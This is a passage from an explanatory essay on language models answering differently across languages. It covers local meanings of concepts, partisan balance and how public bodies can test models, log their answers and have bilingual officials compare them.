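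A model that is faithful to a language can also end up reflecting the views of whoever writes the most in it. Many people speak Russian without sharing the views of Russian state media, and many Chinese speakers live outside China. A model that matches the most common opinion in a language may serve these people badly.

#### The case for local meaning

A model that answers consistently across languages has to use one meaning for each concept, and for most models that may well be the English one. A Japanese speaker who asks whether a trainee knows how to do a job would then get an answer based on the English meaning of "know", with nothing to indicate the change. Weeber and colleagues note that surveys show differences of opinion between European countries, but that the models' answers hardly reflect them. That uniformity is a defect for someone who wants to know how a proposal will sound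 to Italian voters.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that some variation is legitimate, since a Portuguese text about public transport may reasonably discuss different institutions than a Chinese one. They doubt that this explains their results, because they compared each model's neutral passages with its partisan ones in the same language. But what counts as balanced also varies between public debates in different languages, and a model may have learned those differences too.

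A sensible standard would depend on the question. Answers about a particular country's law should agree in every language, but answers about what a word means to its speakers should reflect how they use it. Questions about what a government ought to do are harder, and it may be best for the model to give the main arguments and say where opinion differs. Replacing a disputed word in the question with explicit conditions often removes the conflict. For example, "has operated the machine under supervision for ten hours" leaves much less room for disagreement than "knows how to operate the machine".

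### What public bodies can do

Governments can deal with the differences before the question about concepts is answered. Wang and Suresh recommend the simplest measure for a service that answers the public, which is to ask for the relevant location when a question depends on national rules, or to begin by stating which country the answer covers. The service shouldn't infer the location from the language alone. Asking every time would be tiresome, so a city's benefits service could assume the city and say so.

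A service can also supply the current official text with each question, so that the model relies less on what it learned from training data in each language. This matters especially in bodies such as the European Union, where laws are equally authentic in 24 languages. An official who asks about a regulation in Finnish should get the same interpretation as one who asks in French. If the answers differ, a lawyer should check whether the two texts diverge before attributing the difference to the model.

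Routing every question through English would make the answers more uniform and easier to audit. It would also expose every user to the assumptions a model makes in English and to translation errors in both directions. For rare languages that a model understands poorly, the gain in accuracy may outweigh these drawbacks. For major languages, it would be better to ask in the original language and repeat a sample of questions in English as a check.

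Before adopting a model, an organisation should test it on its own questions in all its working languages. The test needs a baseline for ordinary variation:

effect of language = disagreement between languages − disagreement between rewordings in one language

If a model changes its recommendation in 30% of comparisons between Finnish and English, and in 22% of comparisons between two Finnish wordings, only 8 percentage points are due to the change of language. Wording is then the bigger problem, and asking each question in several ways would help more than switching languages. Switching models might also help. Although Amayuelas and colleagues found similar patterns in all 11 models they tested, Barmettler's results on Swiss referendums show how much models can differ on a particular task.

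Staff also need a way to notice when answers differ between languages. If a Geneva office asks about a proposal in French and a Zurich office asks about it in German, each will see only its own answer unless someone compares them. Recording the question, language, model version and answer makes that comparison possible. For an important decision, the organisation could ask in at least two languages and have a bilingual official examine any disagreement. The official should check the answers against the law even when they agree, because a model can make the same mistake in both languages.
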